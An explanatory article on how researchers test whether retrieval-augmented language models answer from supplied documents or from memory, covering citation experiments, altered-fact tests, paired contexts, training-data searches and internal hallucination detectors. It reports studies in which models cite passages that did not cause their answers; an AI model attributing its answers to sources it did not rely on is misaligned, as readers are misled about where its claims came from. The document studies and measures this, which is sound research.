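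Citations that a model writes along with its answer might be better evidence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. This is a stricter sense of faithfulness than agreement with the supplied text. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG, by copying a few words of its answer onto the end of another passage and asking the question again. A phrase like "Emperor penguin" supports nothing on its own, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered passage. When the same statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document and 57% if the passage was relevant but previously uncited.

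Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. When they added words to relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the citation moved to the altered passage for about 13% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9% on a set based on other web text. Without the added words, models almost never cited a passage taken from another question (17 of 7,625 cases). Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better, which is unsurprising because their training didn't reward accurate citations.

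These experiments show that a citation can be a poor guide to where an answer came from, but they don't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have used the article about Ledger both times and chosen the second citation badly. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that, once the cartoon passage contains the words, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B and found that its citation decisions relied heavily on shallow cues, such as matching names.

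### Changing the fact and asking again

A more direct test of reliance changes the decisive fact and leaves everything else alone. For unit 12, the tester first asks the question with the real lease and gets "sixty days". The tester then changes "sixty" to "seventy-five" in clause 17 and wherever else the period appears, and asks again with the same passages. If the model now answers "seventy-five", its answer followed the document. If it still answers "sixty", the figure came from somewhere else, perhaps a missed copy, another lease or a guess. Because models can answer differently from one run to the next, the tester should run both versions several times and compare

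$$P(\text{"seventy-five"} \mid \text{altered lease}) - P(\text{"seventy-five"} \mid \text{original lease})$$

A difference near 1 means that the answer follows the lease, and a difference near 0 means that it doesn't.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this kind of test on 800 factual questions, changing numbers (mostly dates) in the retrieved passages. Among the cases they could classify, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave the original value 1.2% of the time, the largest (14 billion parameters) 13.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B 15.7%. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these remembered answers, about as often as to answers taken from the passages.

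The measured rate depends on how plausible the altered fact is:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B kept the original | Qwen2.5-14B kept the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A notice period of 75 days is a better test than one of 600 days, because the model might treat 600 days as a typing error.

A model may also be right to doubt the altered text. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered value, stated the one it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. This may be the most useful answer for a reader, but it doesn't fit a test that classes each answer as coming from either the document or memory. Abbas and colleagues counted these cases as use of the document. Without them, the model's rate of answering from memory would be 20% instead of 13.3%.

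The first version of their test could also leak the original answer, because they had changed the passages but not the titles. A passage with the date 2029 could still be headed "2016 Summer Olympics", so a model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title. Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates.

If a model gives the new figure after a document is altered, this is direct evidence only about the altered document. It shows that the document can determine the answer, but memory may still have contributed to the original answer. When a published rule is both in the model's memory and in the document, either might be enough to produce the answer.

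### Copies in a large corpus

A large archive makes the test harder because other documents may repeat the original fact. Suppose emails and summary sheets also give the sixty-day period for unit 12, and each independently has a 10% chance of reaching the context. If the tester alters only the lease, the chance that at least one of these other documents reaches the context is 10% with one document, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. The model can then answer "sixty" from an email, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it answered from memory. The email also conflicts with the altered lease, so the test partly measures which source the model follows.

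The tester can avoid most of this by altering the retrieved passages instead of the archive. But a program that replaces "sixty" will miss "two months" or an end date calculated in an email. If an agent runs further searches, the tester has to alter those results too.

Tests that delete a passage have the same weakness. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a dataset whose makers masked parts of a page to find which part an answer depended on, and then dropped ambiguous questions. The dataset kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once but only 37% of those whose fact had a copy. Results from such a dataset are therefore less informative about repetitive archives. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) instead groups similar passages and removes each group as a whole. That would work for three emails that repeat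 clause 17, but it might also remove the notice clauses of other units.

### The same question with and without the evidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, compared answers to the same question in two contexts, one with the necessary fact and one without it. They used 3,344 such pairs and told 39 open-weight models to answer only from the context. If $y^+$ is the response with the evidence and $y^-$ the response without it, their strict score is

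$$P(y^+ \text{ is correct and } y^- \text{ is an abstention})$$

The table gives averages over the four parts of the test for some of the models.

| Model | Answered without the evidence | Abstained despite the evidence | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
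| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |

For 35 of the 39 models, answering without the evidence was clearly the more common error. Ten of the twelve Qwen models tested both with and without reasoning made this error more often with reasoning on. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer without the evidence. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign of memory, though some of these answers could be guesses.

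A model could get a high strict score by using the document only to decide whether a question is answerable, then answering from memory. Part of the test checks for this by pairing true contexts with altered ones. Llama 3.3 70B answered 86.4% of these questions correctly from the true contexts and 34.5% from the altered ones. Extra abstentions explain only seven percentage points of the drop. Memory probably explains much of the rest, but the accuracy score doesn't distinguish remembered answers from other wrong answers.

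The pairs were also useful for training. When the answerable and unanswerable examples came from different datasets, Llama-3.1-8B seemed to learn to abstain based on the dataset. It wrongly abstained on 62% of answerable questions of one type. Training on matched pairs reduced this to 8%.

### When the training data are known

In most tests, researchers have to guess what a model remembers. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, could check what their models had been trained on because they used nanochat, a family of small models whose initial training text is a public collection of 97 million web documents. They searched the collection for answers to two sets of questions and used another model to check that each matching page answered the question. They found answers to 66% of the questions from Natural Questions and 71% of those from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia passages.

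Without documents, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 11.4% of the SQuAD questions whose answers were in its training data, and to 1.5% of the others. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on facts found on more than fifty pages as on facts found on one to five.

When the 1.9-billion-parameter model also received the right passage, it scored 67.2% on the questions whose answers it had trained on and 55.4% on the rest. The 55.4% score is good evidence that the model used the passage, because it could answer almost none of those questions from memory. The lease of unit 12 is a similar case.

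Gu and colleagues take the gap between the two figures to mean that memory adds to what the passage provides. But questions about facts that appear on many web pages may also be easier. When an LLM judge graded the answers, the gap shrank from 12 points to 5, so part of it came from the wording of the answers. Training two copies of the model, one with the relevant pages and one without, would be a fairer test. Gu and colleagues' method would also be difficult to apply to most commercial models, because outsiders can't search their training data.

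### Signals inside the model

Some researchers look for signs of memory in the model's internal calculations. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, compute two scores as the model writes each token:

- The context score measures use of the documents. For each attention calculation, it takes the tenth of the context tokens that receive the most attention and measures how similar their internal vectors are to that of the new token.
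- The memory score concerns the feed-forward networks, parts of each layer that earlier research links to stored facts. It measures how much each network changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

The detector adds up the memory scores $P$ from selected layers and subtracts the context scores $E$ from selected attention calculations, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to labelled examples:

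$$H = \alpha \sum P - \beta \sum E$$

A high $H$ suggests a hallucination. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe RAGLens, a hallucination detector that uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. RAGLens records the highest value each feature reaches during an answer, keeps the 1,000 features most informative about hallucination in labelled examples, and adds up a separately fitted effect for each. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, becomes active before unsupported numbers and dates.

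The table compares the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Each cell gives the result on RAGTruth and then on Dolly, a set of answers written from accurate documents. Each ReDeEP figure is for whichever version of it scored higher.

| Model | ReDeEP | RAGLens |
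|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.84, 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82, 0.84 | 0.90, 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75, 0.74 | not compared |

Xiong and colleagues also applied RAGLens to Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and two small Qwen3 models. A RAGLens detector trained on one kind of text doesn't always work well on another. With Llama-2-7B, a detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 on AggreFact, a collection of summaries, but one trained on AggreFact scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth.

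### Cause or correlation

Sun, Zang and colleagues tested for causation by disturbing the parts of Llama-2-7B that they had linked to hallucination. Adding noise to the attention calculations that copy text, or amplifying the selected feed-forward networks, made the model worse at predicting faithful answers than the same changes elsewhere did. This shows that these parts affect faithful writing, but ordinary hallucinations could still have other causes. Their attempt to correct the model is more persuasive, because GPT-4o judged the answers somewhat more truthful when they strengthened the copying and weakened those networks while the model was writing. They describe the two scores as proxies.

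The RAGLens intervention tested Llama-3.1-8B on a text that mentioned no age and an answer that began "at the age of". Setting the feature for unsupported numbers to zero made the model continue with "25", while setting it to a high value made it write "an unspecified age". Surprisingly, strengthening a feature that predicts hallucination prevented one. The feature therefore seems to act more like a warning than a cause, although the evidence is only a few examples.

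Both detectors also learned from labels that record whether the document supports the answer, not whether the model used the document. If a model remembers a published rule and the supplied file agrees, the training examples count the answer as faithful even if the model never used the file. RAGLens can also judge text that another model wrote. The AggreFact summaries came from older systems such as BART and PEGASUS, so Llama-2-7B's internal state can't show whether those systems used their documents, only whether Llama-2-7B detects a mismatch between the document and the summary.

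Abbas and colleagues did have labels for whether the model relied on the documents, obtained from their altered passages, and they compared ten ways of predicting those labels. The best methods compared the model's probabilities at the disputed value with and without the documents, and their AUC averaged about 0.79. Probabilities measured only with the documents present predicted reliance no better than chance for five of the six models.

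Even the better signal mostly indicates whether a model can produce an answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the disputed values without documents, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. In a simulation of warnings to readers, at most 45% of the flagged answers had come from memory.

A standard check of whether the cited passage supports the answer also did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they remember. That explains why support checks fail on ordinary documents, but not why this one failed in their experiment, where the altered passages contradicted the remembered answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the stated value for none of the 35 remembered answers and for 96.5% of the cited answers that followed the passages. Searching the passage for the number would have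 separated the two groups, so the checker was missing plain contradictions.

The comparison left out signals from attention and other internal states, so it doesn't show how well ReDeEP or RAGLens would detect whether a model relied on the document or its memory. Running both methods on the altered passages would show whether they can identify a correct answer that came from memory.
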